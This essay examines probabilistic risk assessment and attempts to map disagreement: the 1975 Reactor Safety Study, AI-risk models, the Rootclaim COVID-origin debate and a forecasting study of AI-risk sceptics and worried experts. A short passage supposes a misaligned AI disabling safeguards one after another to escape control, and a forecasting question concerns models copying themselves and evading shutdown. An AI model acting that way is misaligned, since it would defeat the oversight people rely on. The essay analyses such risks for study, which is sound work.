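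In 1957 a US government report put an upper limit on the damage from a large reactor accident, but experts at the time didn't think anyone could estimate how likely such an accident was. Fifteen years later the Atomic Energy Commission wanted an estimate anyway. Wellock (2021), in *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, describes how it recruited Norman Rasmussen, a professor of nuclear engineering at MIT. The work took three years, 60 people and about $4 million. The result was the NRC's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), also known by its report number, WASH-1400. (The NRC, or Nuclear Regulatory Commission, had replaced the older commission as regulator that January.)

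Rasmussen's team estimated the chance of a meltdown from failures of pumps, valves and people, for which they had some data. American power reactors of the kind they studied had run for about 200 reactor-years without a meltdown, which was too short a record to estimate the chance directly. Even if the true chance were one in 100 per reactor per year, there would be a 13% chance of seeing no meltdown in that time (0.99²⁰⁰).

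They used two kinds of diagram. An event tree starts with a first failure and branches according to whether each safety system then works. A fault tree starts with the failure of one system and works backwards to its possible causes. Suppose, to take an invented example, that a cooling pipe has a one in 1,000 chance of breaking each year. The emergency cooling system must then take over, and its fault tree looks like this:

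- Emergency cooling fails if either of these happens:
  - Both pumps fail. Each fails 1 time in 100, so both fail 1 time in 10,000 if the failures are independent.
  - The pumps' shared power supply fails, which happens 1 time in 1,000.

Adding the two gives 0.0001 + 0.001 = 0.0011. (The sum slightly overcounts cases in which both happen.) This number goes into the event tree. If the containment building fails early in one meltdown out of ten, the branches are:

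| After the pipe breaks | Result | Chance per year |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency cooling works | No meltdown | About 1 in 1,000 |
| Cooling fails, containment holds at first | Meltdown, smaller release | About 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Cooling fails, containment fails early | Meltdown, large release | About 1 in 9,000,000 |

The weak point is the assumption that the pumps fail independently. Suppose one pump failure in ten is what engineers call a common-cause failure, in which something like a flood or a maintenance mistake disables both pumps. Both pumps then fail about 1 time in 1,000, and the chance of a meltdown nearly doubles.

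Rasmussen's team followed thousands of such paths and put the chance of a meltdown at about one in 20,000 per reactor per year. With 100 reactors, that is about one meltdown every 200 years. They estimated that most meltdowns would kill nobody in the short term. They put the chance of an accident that killed 1,000 people or more at one in a million per year for all 100 reactors together, about the same as the chance of a meteor killing that many. The team said their estimates could be off by a factor of five in either direction, so the chance of a meltdown could be between one in 4,000 and one in 100,000 per reactor per year.

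The comparison with meteors covered only deaths soon after the accident, so a reader who remembered only that comparison would have missed the later cancers. In the same summary, the team estimated that an accident with a one in a million chance per reactor per year could cause about 170 extra cancers a year, mostly over a few decades, or about 5,000 over 30 years. These would be hard to notice because the exposed population would have 17,000 cancers a year anyway.

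### A sound method with bad error bars

In 1977 the NRC appointed a panel of seven, chaired by the physicist Harold Lewis, that included earlier critics and defenders of the study. In *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978) called the method sound and recommended using it more widely. They couldn't tell whether the estimated probability of a meltdown was too high or too low, but they were certain that its stated uncertainty was too small.

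There were reasons to expect errors in both directions. Rasmussen's team had often used cautious figures from regulators and could not quantify how well operators might improvise during an accident. Both would make the estimate too high. But the team had treated common-cause failures poorly and might have missed some accidents. They had studied only two reactors in detail, then applied the results to 98 others. Many of those lacked an automatic pump shutdown that had cut one of the calculated meltdown risks tenfold.

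The panel's most striking example is about control rods, which stop the nuclear reaction when they slide into the core. Rasmussen's team wanted the chance that three neighbouring rods would all fail. One rod fails about one time in 10,000, or 10⁻⁴. If the failures are independent, all three fail with a probability of 10⁻⁴ × 10⁻⁴ × 10⁻⁴ = 10⁻¹². If one failure in a hundred affects all three rods, the probability is 10⁻² × 10⁻⁴ = 10⁻⁶. The team treated these figures as lower and upper bounds, and took the square root of their product:

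√(10⁻¹² × 10⁻⁶) = 10⁻⁹, or one in a billion.

Lewis and colleagues wrote that the arbitrariness of this way of combining the two bounds "boggles the mind". An ordinary average would give an answer about 500 times as high. They thought the lower bound absurd, because it was calculated as if nothing could ever disable several rods at once, yet using it reduced the answer a thousandfold. With so little data, they would have preferred a range to a single number.

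Lewis and colleagues also pointed out that nobody can prove a fault tree complete. Rasmussen's team had admitted this, but thought they probably hadn't missed anything that would change the total risk much. Lewis's group wasn't convinced that fires, earthquakes and accidents started by people added as little to that risk as the study claimed.

Defenders of the study disputed how large its errors were. Science Applications, Inc.'s *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review* concluded that the study had most likely overstated the risk by a factor of 12. But it also judged the study's original uncertainty range too narrow by a factor of 13. *WASH-1400*, a 1981 paper in *Nuclear Technology*, compared the study's predictions with operating experience. It cites an industry report that found the uncertainty perhaps understated, but not necessarily "greatly" so.

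### Three Mile Island

The NRC summarized the panel's criticisms in a 1979 press release. The agency partly rejected the study, withdrawing its endorsement of the executive summary, the part most people had read.

That March, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania lost its normal supply of cooling water and shut down. A relief valve stuck open and let coolant escape. The operators misunderstood what was happening and cut back the emergency cooling, and part of the core melted.

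Regulators had concentrated on dramatic failures, such as the largest pipe breaking. Rasmussen's team had found that unplanned shutdowns, small leaks and human error were important contributors to the risk, and the accident involved all three. Six months before the accident, Lewis and colleagues had complained that the NRC's research and rules didn't adequately reflect this finding. The study had already helped by identifying a check valve problem as the largest contributor to the meltdown risk in one of the two reactor types, and the affected plants had dealt with it by 1978.

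The accident is some evidence against the headline estimate of a one in 20,000 chance of a meltdown per reactor per year. At that rate, the chance of a meltdown within the first 500 reactor-years was about 2.5%. At one in 4,000, the worst figure in the stated range, it was about 12%. A single accident can't establish the true rate, but it fits the panel's view that the range was too narrow.

After the accident, the part of the study that had proved useful stayed in use despite criticism of the overall risk estimate. In 1989 the NRC published a draft study of five plants that updated and improved on Rasmussen's work. The method, called probabilistic risk assessment, now plays a major role in regulation, although the NRC combines its results with engineering judgement. One NRC benchmark is a chance of core damage below one in 10,000 per reactor per year.

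### What reactors had that AI lacks

People who model AI risk often cite this history. Jackson and colleagues say the Reactor Safety Study in particular inspired them, and *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* draws on the same two kinds of tree. These modelers hope a first attempt at numbers, even a poor one, will give critics something specific to improve.

But Rasmussen's team had advantages that AI modellers don't have. They knew which parts a reactor contained, and had records of how often many of those parts failed. They also knew that a large release of radioactivity requires the fuel to melt, and that physics limits the ways in which that can happen. Nobody has found a similar step that every AI catastrophe must include. Jackson and colleagues note that language models work in open-ended environments, reach decisions in ways that are hard to inspect, and can fail in ways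 that hide the error.

Safeguards against AI may also fail together more often than pumps do. A flood can disable two pumps by chance, but a misaligned system that wanted to escape control might disable one safeguard and then look for the next. In that case, multiplying the separately measured failure rates of five safeguards could produce a number as meaningless as the one for the control rods.

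The comparison works better for AI-enabled cyberattacks, which is where the SaferAI group behind the methodology began. If its model predicts that AI will increase the damage tenfold and the damage doesn't rise, reviewers will know the model is wrong somewhere. A model of human disempowerment can't be tested that way, but it might still reveal the equivalent of a faulty valve, such as a single safeguard that several others depend on. That would be worth knowing even if nobody believed the model's overall estimate.

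### A $100,000 bet on the origin of COVID-19

The Israeli entrepreneur Saar Wilf founded Rootclaim, a project that uses probabilities to answer disputed questions. He offered to bet $100,000 against anyone who disagreed with its conclusions. One of these was that the COVID-19 virus had probably leaked from a laboratory in Wuhan, the Chinese city where the pandemic began. Peter Miller, a programmer and physics student who had never debated before, took the bet, although the money was a large part of his savings. Astral Codex Ten's *Practically-A-Book Review*, by the blogger Scott Alexander, describes what happened. (Alexander held the stakes and received $1,000 for it.)

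The debate had three video sessions, on the early cases, the virus's genes and how to weigh the evidence. In each, both sides argued for an hour and a half, then answered questions for three hours. The biotech entrepreneur Yuri Deigin took Wilf's place in the session on genetics. The two sides agreed on two judges and paid them $5,000 each for about 100 hours of work. The judges were Will van Treuren, who had a background in bacteriology and immunology, and Eric Stansifer, an applied mathematician with experience in modelling viruses.

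Miller argued that the virus had spread from wild animals to people at Wuhan's Huanan seafood market. The first five confirmed cases were vendors there, and about half of the first 40 had some link to it. Wilf and Deigin answered that the market had only amplified an outbreak that began elsewhere. They pointed out that the Wuhan Institute of Virology studied coronaviruses, and that in 2018 it had joined a proposal to add a furin cleavage site, which helps a virus infect human airways, to some of them. The COVID-19 virus has this site, but none of its roughly 1,500 known relatives does. Miller replied that the proposal assigned that work to American colleagues, that no funder had accepted it, and that the institute had no known virus close enough to start from.

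Both judges decided for Miller in early 2024.

### From evidence to odds

Wilf's method expresses each piece of evidence as a Bayes factor, which compares how likely the evidence is under two hypotheses:

Bayes factor = P(evidence | leak) / P(evidence | animal origin).

Multiplying the starting odds by all the factors gives the final odds. Suppose the two explanations are equally likely at first. One clue is 10 times as likely if there was a leak, and another is 50 times as likely if the virus came from an animal. The odds of a leak are then 1 × 10 × 1/50 = 1/5, a probability of about 17%. As with Carlsmith's premises, each factor has to take the earlier clues into account.

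The people who analysed the debate mostly accepted the same basic facts, but gave them very different factors.

Miller thought the first known cases were 10,000 times as likely to appear at the market if the virus came from an animal as they were if it leaked. About one Wuhan resident in 10,000 worked there, so he gave a leak only a one in 10,000 chance of surfacing there first. Wilf objected that Miller had left out the chance of an animal outbreak beginning somewhere else, such as a restaurant. He put the chance of one starting at this market below 10%, and later below 3%. For a leak, he thought a chance below 1% was overconfident, since the market was crowded and other seafood markets had also had early outbreaks. The market start then favours an animal origin by a factor of at most 10, or 3 with the later figure. Wilf also counted two findings in favour of a leak. No wild-animal vendor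 had a documented infection (a factor of 6.6), and nobody had found an infected host animal (a factor of 4). Starting from 10 to 1 against a leak, this gives 0.1 × 6.6 × 4 = 2.64, so his figures for the market as a whole slightly favoured a leak.

Alexander started with Miller's ratio of 10,000 to 1 for an animal origin. He divided it by four because the market provided perhaps a quarter of an animal virus's chances to reach people in Wuhan, and by another five because Wilf disagreed so strongly. This left 500 to 1.

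The location of the pandemic favoured a leak. Miller estimated that 1.5% of pandemics from animals in the region would start in Wuhan, or perhaps 5% to 10% because the city is a centre of trade. If a leak was certain to happen in Wuhan, these figures imply a factor of between 10 and 67 in favour of a leak. Alexander thought Miller did worst on this question, because laboratories in other Chinese cities did much less research on coronaviruses.

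Wilf said the furin cleavage site favored a lab leak by a factor of only 20 or 30 (Astral Codex Ten mentions both figures), though he said he could have argued for a million. Miller replied that this site would have been a strange choice for an engineer, because the standard version is simpler and scientists expected it to work better.

No one gave a convincing number for some of the evidence. Early in the pandemic there were two strains, A and B. Strain A is closer to the bat viruses, but B was twice as common and more varied, as if it had been spreading in people for longer. Miller thought that two infected animals had brought the strains to the market a few days apart, B first. Deigin thought that A had spread unnoticed and mutated into B, which then got a head start at the market. Weissman, who favours a leak, points out in *Open Letter to Scott Alexander* that both stories need a somewhat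 unlikely event, and says he has seen no calculation, even a crude one, of which is less likely.

### Why did the totals differ so much?

Alexander compared six analyses, by Miller, Wilf, the two judges, himself and Daniel Filan, who had also watched the debate. Their final odds differed by a factor of 10²³. Much of this gap comes from a slide on which Miller multiplied about twenty factors and put the chance of a leak at around one in 5 × 10²⁵. Alexander later explained in Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Comments On The Lab Leak Debate* that Miller's extreme odds had been "100% trolling", a joke mocking Rootclaim, and apologized for presenting them as partly serious.

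Without Miller, the range was still about seven orders of magnitude. The four people who weren't in the debate all strongly favoured an animal origin, but their odds differed by a factor of 50. In a closer case, a difference that large would matter a great deal, because it could turn an 80% probability into 7%.

Long multiplications like Miller's also risk the first error on Yudkowsky's list, ignoring how the steps depend on one another. If an engineer has a one in ten chance of choosing an unusual furin site and a one in 20 chance of adding an unusual extra amino acid to it, multiplying gives a one in 200 chance of both. But an engineer deliberately testing odd designs might well do both.

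The analysts also had to decide what counted as a leak. Deigin suggested that the scientists might have copied natural features to learn how pandemics begin. That would explain why the virus looks natural, but this version needs a lower starting probability because it also assumes the scientists had that aim. Levin's later *A Bayesian Assessment of the Origins of COVID-19* (2025) compares an accidental leak of an engineered virus with the spread of a natural virus from a wild mammal. A scientist who caught a natural virus while handling samples would fit neither description. In that case, the furin cleavage site, the strongest genetic clue for a leak, would be as surprising as if an animal trader had caught the virus, so it would no longer favor a leak.

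The largest disagreement was about extreme numbers. Wilf's example is a DNA match that only one innocent person in a billion would produce by chance. The laboratory might also have mixed up the samples, or someone might have planted the evidence. If such things happen once in a thousand cases, the factor for guilt can't be much more than 1,000, rather than a billion. Wilf made the same objection to Miller's factor of 10,000.

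Alexander agreed with the principle but warned that people can take it too far. Someone could list 100 independent ways the sun might fail to rise tomorrow and, out of modesty, give each a 1% chance. Those estimates would imply that the sun has only a 37% chance of rising. The allowance for unknown mistakes is a matter of judgement, as it is in the formula that Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg proposed.

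### The reply to the verdict

Wilf accepted that he had lost the bet but not that he was wrong, and after the debate Rootclaim raised its probability of a leak. Wilf (2024), in *Rootclaim's COVID-19 Origins debate results*, complains that he had moderated his factors to allow for errors and Miller hadn't, so when the judges couldn't tell who was right and settled on something in between, the result favoured Miller.

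The arithmetic behind this complaint is correct. If each side has one excellent clue, and one side claims a factor of 10,000 while the other claims only 20, multiplying gives odds of 500 to 1 for the side that claimed more. But both judges said they had relied mainly on ordinary reasoning. Stansifer wrote 30,000 words before attempting a calculation, and doubted that calculation was an appropriate method. Van Treuren thought such calculations "maximize legibility, not objectivity" and tend to hide intuition in the choice of numbers. Wilf had also conceded during the debate that Miller knew far more about the subject, and Alexander thought most of Wilf's specific claims had failed under questioning.

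Wilf (2024) answered Alexander at length that April in *COVID origins debate*, but by then the dispute had narrowed. Wilf thinks everything except the market points to a leak, so the question depends on whether the market is strong evidence or almost none. The numbers helped Wilf and his critics see which disagreement mattered most, although they didn't resolve it. Better data might have, but the Chinese authorities had the market's animals killed without testing any of its raccoon dogs, the species Miller suspected most.

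The wider dispute also continued. Around the time of the verdict, a group of superforecasters gave an animal origin a 75% chance, and a survey of 168 scientists also favoured it. Among the American public, 66% believed in a leak and 16% in a natural origin. Jay Bhattacharya, the director of the US National Institutes of Health, has since invited the writer Matt Ridley to speak there about his search for the virus's origin. The virologist Angela Rasmussen responded with exasperation to believers in a leak in *Five Reasons Why It Still Wasn't a Lab Leak*.

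Alexander suggested that Wilf stop debating and instead train five other people in the method, have them analyse the same difficult questions independently, and show that they reached similar answers. This is much the same as the first test Graydon and Holloway suggested for safety arguments.

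## Does mapping a disagreement bring the parties closer?

After three long sessions arguing over explicit numbers, Wilf lost his bet and Rootclaim raised its probability of a leak. Whether the exercise failed depends on its purpose. A map might bring people to agree, improve their judgement, or only show them where they disagree. Any of these can happen without the others. For example, two people can come to agree on something false, or learn exactly where they differ without either changing their mind.

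### Eight weeks of argument about AI

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute ran something close to a direct test (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*). It brought together 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 people who were worried about AI, mostly safety researchers. For eight weeks they read, made forecasts and argued on a private forum. Every two weeks each participant had a video call with someone from the other side, and both had to summarize the other's view. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median worried participant 31.

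They forecast whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. An existential catastrophe meant either human extinction or a collapse that kept the world's population below a million, or its economy below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years.

| Median forecast | At the start | At the end |
|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% |
| Worried participants | 25% | 20% |

Even this small convergence may have had little to do with the discussion. Six worried participants lowered their forecasts, but three of them attributed the change to how governments and the public had reacted to AI that spring, after the release of GPT-4. Another moved some probability from catastrophe to an AI takeover, which didn't meet the definition of catastrophe if enough people survived, so that person may have been just as worried as before.

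Misunderstanding doesn't seem to be the main reason the gap persisted. At the end, the participants listed the best arguments for each side, and their summaries of their opponents' case mostly matched what the opponents wrote. They had also noticed the difference in framing that separates Carlsmith from Soares. Sceptics said that many things would have to go wrong for a catastrophe to happen, while worried participants said that many things would have to go right to avoid one. But Rosenberg and colleagues concede that people can summarize an argument without understanding it deeply, and some participants complained that the other side had misunderstood them.

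The project was better at locating the disagreement. Both groups thought it about 90% likely that AI would outperform people in nearly all economically relevant mental work by 2100. But they disagreed about when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future. The median worried participant said 2045 and the median sceptic said 2450. The groups were much closer on a wider set of disasters over the next thousand years, which included the loss of half the population and very low well-being. The sceptics gave these 30% and the worried group 40%. Much of the gap in the table therefore reflects the time frame and the definition of catastrophe, which a map would hide if its top claim were only "AI will cause a catastrophe".

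### What would change their minds?

The participants and organizers suggested about 250 possible cruxes, and the institute turned the most promising into forecasting questions, nearly all with a deadline of 2030. Participants estimated how likely each event was and how likely a catastrophe would be if it happened. The institute used these estimates to calculate how much the answer to each question should narrow the gap.

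The best question was about METR, an organization that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities. Will it or a similar group conclude by the end of 2030 that leading models can copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down? The institute used the forecasts of two participants, under the aliases Blake and Yael, to show what the answer would do:

| | Chance of this finding | Catastrophe now | If it happens | If it doesn't |
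|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blake, a sceptic | 15% | 0.20% | 0.22% | 0.20% |
| Yael, worried | 31.5% | 22.9% | 30.5% | 19.4% |
| Gap in percentage points | | 22.7 | 30.3 | 19.2 |

If METR made such a finding, Yael would become much more worried and Blake only slightly more, so their disagreement would grow. It would shrink only if years passed without such a finding. When the two outcomes are weighted by a combination of their forecasts, the gap should shrink by about one percentage point, or 5%.

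Arithmetic limits what any question can do, so the result for the best of so many questions is less poor than it sounds. Someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 0.1% can give at most a 10% chance to news that would raise their estimate to 1%, because 10% of 1% is already 0.1%. News that would greatly raise a sceptic's estimate must therefore be something the sceptic thinks unlikely. The institute also didn't ask what people would think if several surprising things happened together.

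Other answers would push the groups apart. Among the questions with a 2030 deadline, the most informative for the worried group was whether at least three of five named alignment researchers would halve their estimates of the risk. If they did, the median worried participant's estimate would drop to 6%, and the median sceptic's wouldn't change. For the sceptics, the most informative question was whether superforecasters would become more worried. Both groups expected to be swayed most by people like themselves, presumably because they trusted those people to recognize good evidence.

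A more basic problem for mapmakers is that people can disagree about whether the same evidence raises or lowers the risk. Participants considered what they would conclude if the world economy grew by more than 15% in some year before 2070. Ten thought this would make catastrophe more likely, eight thought it would make it less likely, and four saw no difference. Some took such growth as evidence that people can control powerful AI, and others as evidence that more dangerous AI is coming. A single arrow from growth to risk, labeled "raises" or "lowers", will misrepresent at least 12 of these 22 people.

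People may also be wrong about their own cruxes. Worried participants often said that new policies would hardly affect their estimates, yet some lowered their estimates during the project because of policy news. Another question was about AI killing large and growing numbers of people in two separate events. After about ten minutes' thought, the median worried participant said this would raise their estimate of catastrophe to 37%. When worried participants spent about an hour on a version of the same question, their median estimate was 17%, lower than their estimate if the events didn't happen.

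In a related study, the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts to draw "conditional trees", simplified Bayesian networks, to find informative questions. According to *Conditional Trees* (2024), by the public forecasting site Metaculus, 21 AI experts took part, and the final question was whether AI would reduce the human population below 5,000 before 2100. Metaculus invited anyone to forecast that question, the four most informative earlier signs, and how each sign would change the chance of the final outcome, so outsiders can put their own numbers on some of the tree's arrows. But nobody can check those numbers against the final outcome for decades, and a forecast of what follows from an event can't be scored if the event never happens.

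One question in the 2023 project was about AI solving novel mathematical problems by 2030. The median worried participant thought this 10% likely and the median sceptic 20%. AI systems have since solved open problems in mathematics. The participants had predicted that this would change their views little. The sceptics' median estimate of the risk would be 0.12% if it happened and 0.10% if it didn't, and the worried group would be slightly less worried if it happened. The METR question stays open until the end of 2030. Asking the same 22 people again then would show whether their estimates had changed as they predicted.

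### Have the sceptics just not heard the arguments?

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI researchers and engineers and found two clusters. People in one see AI as a tool that will have no goals of its own and that people can always switch off. Those in the other expect advanced AI to develop a drive to preserve itself. Many respondents barely knew the literature on AI safety. 63% had at most heard of instrumental convergence, and 21% knew it well or fairly well. Because those who knew less were also less worried, Field suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity than from disagreement.

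The evidence for this is weak. In Field's survey, the correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking that people overstate catastrophic risks was −0.23, so familiarity accounts for only about 5% of the variation in that opinion. Worry may also lead people to read about safety, rather than reading making them worry. Field then gave respondents one of four short readings, three of them warnings about technology and one an ordinary news story about AI. None of the readings changed their opinions much. A reading of under five minutes is a weak test, but the institute's sceptics spent weeks on the arguments and their opinions barely changed either.

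Newcomers seem more likely to change their estimates. In March 2026 Soares presented the case for AI extinction risk at Harvard, then discussed it with Greg Kestin of the physics department, who raised counterarguments. They surveyed the audience before and after, and 89 people answered both times. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports that the average estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Nine of the 15 people who had known a little about the subject raised their estimates, and none lowered them. Among the ten who called themselves experts, two lowered their estimates and none raised them.

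The audience had chosen to come, the speaker helped write the survey, and some people may have felt pressure to agree. Still, before the event, people who knew more about the subject were not significantly more or less worried than the rest, which doesn't fit Field's explanation well. Newcomers' confidence also rose the most. An hour's discussion evidently persuaded some of them, but their new estimates weren't necessarily more accurate.

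### Distrust of long arguments

Rosenberg and colleagues think the disagreement is partly about prediction in general rather than AI. The sceptics tended to doubt that arguments with many steps can predict complex events, however plausible each step looks. One said that "whenever theory hits reality, reality usually overwhelms theory". Someone with this view may doubt the argument without having a particular premise to deny.

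Suppose a sceptic gives each of the six premises in Carlsmith's argument a probability of 80%, so the argument implies a 26% risk. The sceptic also thinks that only 2% of arguments like this are reliable, and that the risk is 0.5% if this one isn't. The formula that Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg proposed then gives a total risk of 0.26 × 0.02 + 0.005 × 0.98, or about 1%. If an advocate persuaded the sceptic that every premise was certain, the total would rise only to about 2.5%. The crux is the 2% estimate, which a list of premises about AI doesn't include. The five types of premise that Truong and colleagues found in podcast interviews also lack a separate type for doubts about the whole style of reasoning.

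The distrust has some basis, because people have often predicted upheaval from new technology and been wrong. One participant cited the fear that computers would fail at the start of the year 2000. But sceptics also rely on the general belief that the world usually changes slowly, which is no easier to prove. The worried group started from a comparison with the many large mammals that died out when humans arrived on most continents. Both groups agreed that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence, but they disagreed about whether the extraordinary claim is that AI will kill everyone or that humanity will go on living beside something smarter than itself.

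A mapper can add a box for this, such as "long theoretical arguments are a poor guide to new technology", and collect evidence on how such arguments have done in the past. That would be more useful than treating the sceptic as someone who hasn't answered yet. But a more detailed map may make the sceptic more doubtful, because every new box makes the argument look longer. The LessWrong post *all forecasting is conditional forecasting* notes that people often disagree because they see the world differently, so asking everyone about the same list of conditions may miss what matters to them. It suggests putting one's own probabilities into another person's breakdown of the problem.

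Demonstrations may persuade sceptics who distrust theory and would not be moved by another premise. If METR found that models could copy themselves and evade shutdown, the median sceptic's estimate of the risk would rise from 0.1% to 1%. Scientists who design studies together with their opponents seem to have had more success than the institute's participants. In a survey reported in *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% said that someone's beliefs had shifted, 24% said they hadn't, and 41% said it was complicated. Many had learned when each side's theory holds, but two people with opposite forecasts of a single event can't make that kind of progress.

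### Does practice improve judgement?

Making argument maps does seem to improve some kinds of reasoning. *Improving analytical reasoning and argument understanding* (Cullen, Fan et al., 2018) studied a 12-week university seminar in which students used software to diagram arguments from philosophy papers. They improved substantially more than a comparison group on logical reasoning questions from the LSAT, the US law school admission test. Students weren't randomly assigned to the seminar, so those who took it may have been unusually keen. They also received individual feedback every week, which might have helped them even without the diagrams.

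Software can supply some of this support to people who have no teacher. *Individuals vs. BARD* (Korb, Nyberg and colleagues, 2020) describes a system that the US government funded for intelligence analysts. Users take a short online course, build Bayesian networks, compare their work in small groups using the Delphi method, and write a report from a template. If these groups do better than individuals working alone, the reason could be the networks, the discussion or the training. The trial in *Widening Access to Bayesian Problem Solving* isolates the software's effect better, because participants work individually and the control group is also trained, though only in general probabilistic reasoning. Graders give marks for explanations and background as well as for correct probabilities, so the trial also compares the probability answers separately.

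The students and analysts build their own diagrams, as in the courses that Davies and colleagues describe, and they work on problems that someone can mark. Even good results would therefore be weak evidence about whether reading a finished map would improve someone's forecast of an AI catastrophe.

### An agreement about oil platforms

The most encouraging story about agreement comes from southern California, where 27 oil and gas platforms stand offshore. The leases require the owners to remove the platforms completely, which would cost more than $1 billion and destroy the marine life that has grown on them. One alternative, called "rigs to reefs", is to cut off the top of each platform and leave the rest as an artificial reef. The state's natural resources agency asked for a study, and the study team built a shared computer model in Analytica, the software later used for the six-premise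 AI model.

Max Henrion, who runs the company that makes Analytica, worked on the project. *Rigs to reefs a win-win for stakeholders* (Henrion, 2015) explains how people could enter their own priorities for eight considerations, including cost, fish and strict compliance with the leases. They compared the worst and best results at stake, such as losing 10,000 kilograms of fish production a year or spending $250 million, rather than rating fish against money in the abstract.

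In the model, partial removal of the largest platform came out ahead unless someone considered strict compliance as important as cost. No other single priority could reverse the result, and seven of the eight priorities affected it more than the uncertainty about costs did. The model thus showed that the dispute was less about facts than about whether oil companies should keep their promise to remove everything.

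It is less certain how much agreement followed. Henrion says most stakeholders tended to support partial removal. Analytica's *Controversy to consensus* says "almost all", and the abstract of *A multi-attribute decision analysis for decommissioning offshore oil and gas platforms* reports a near-consensus. Advocates of the method have cited a count of 20 out of 22 organizations, which isn't in Henrion's article. These claims all come from people connected with the model.

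An outside account by Hecht (2010), a lawyer writing in the *Southern California Environmental Report Card*, is much less favourable. Hecht found strong feelings on both sides after the study came out. Recreational anglers, the platform operators and some environmentalists favoured conversion, while commercial fishermen and other environmentalists opposed it. Supporters praised the study and opponents criticized its methods. Legislators had introduced their bill before the study was finished, and Hecht concludes that the study "could not meaningfully inform the lawmaking process". The Ocean Science Trust, which commissioned the study, says that legislators altered the bill to reflect some of its findings. Both accounts may be partly right, since Hecht also mentions late changes to the bill.

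The bill passed almost unanimously in 2010, but this is weak evidence that the model changed anyone's mind. Both houses had already passed a similar bill in 2001, years before the model existed, and the governor had vetoed it. The law also did not settle the matter. Coastkeeper, an environmental group that supported conversion, says more than ten years went by without any progress. The Log (2026) reports that nobody had yet converted a platform in state waters under the law, although only four of the 27 platforms are there, by Hecht's figures.

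Even so, a choice among options is in some ways easier to agree on than a forecast. An oil company can support partial removal to save money and a diver can support it to save fish, without either persuading the other of anything. The law also gave the state 55% to 80% of the savings, mostly for marine conservation, which gave some sceptical environmentalists a reason to accept it. No such payment could give an honest person a reason to raise their probability of an AI catastrophe from 0.1% to 20%. People can also adjust a plan, for instance by removing some platforms partially and others completely, until enough of them accept it.

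Some agreement of this kind may be possible on AI. The median sceptic in the institute's project thought there was a 1% chance that AI would kill more than 60% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100, compared with 32% for the worried group. One sceptic said that a 1% chance and a 25% chance of this should lead to the same policies. In Field's survey, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks and 43% agreed that people overstate those risks, so at least a fifth must have agreed with both. People who hold both views could support safety tests alongside someone who expects extinction.

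But partial removal was an unusually easy compromise, because it cost less and avoided most of the environmental damage. Inexpensive safety tests for AI may be a similarly easy compromise. A worldwide ban on superintelligence, which Yudkowsky and Soares want, would mean giving up whatever good the technology might do, and people who put the risk at 0.1% have much less reason to accept that than people who put it at 20%.
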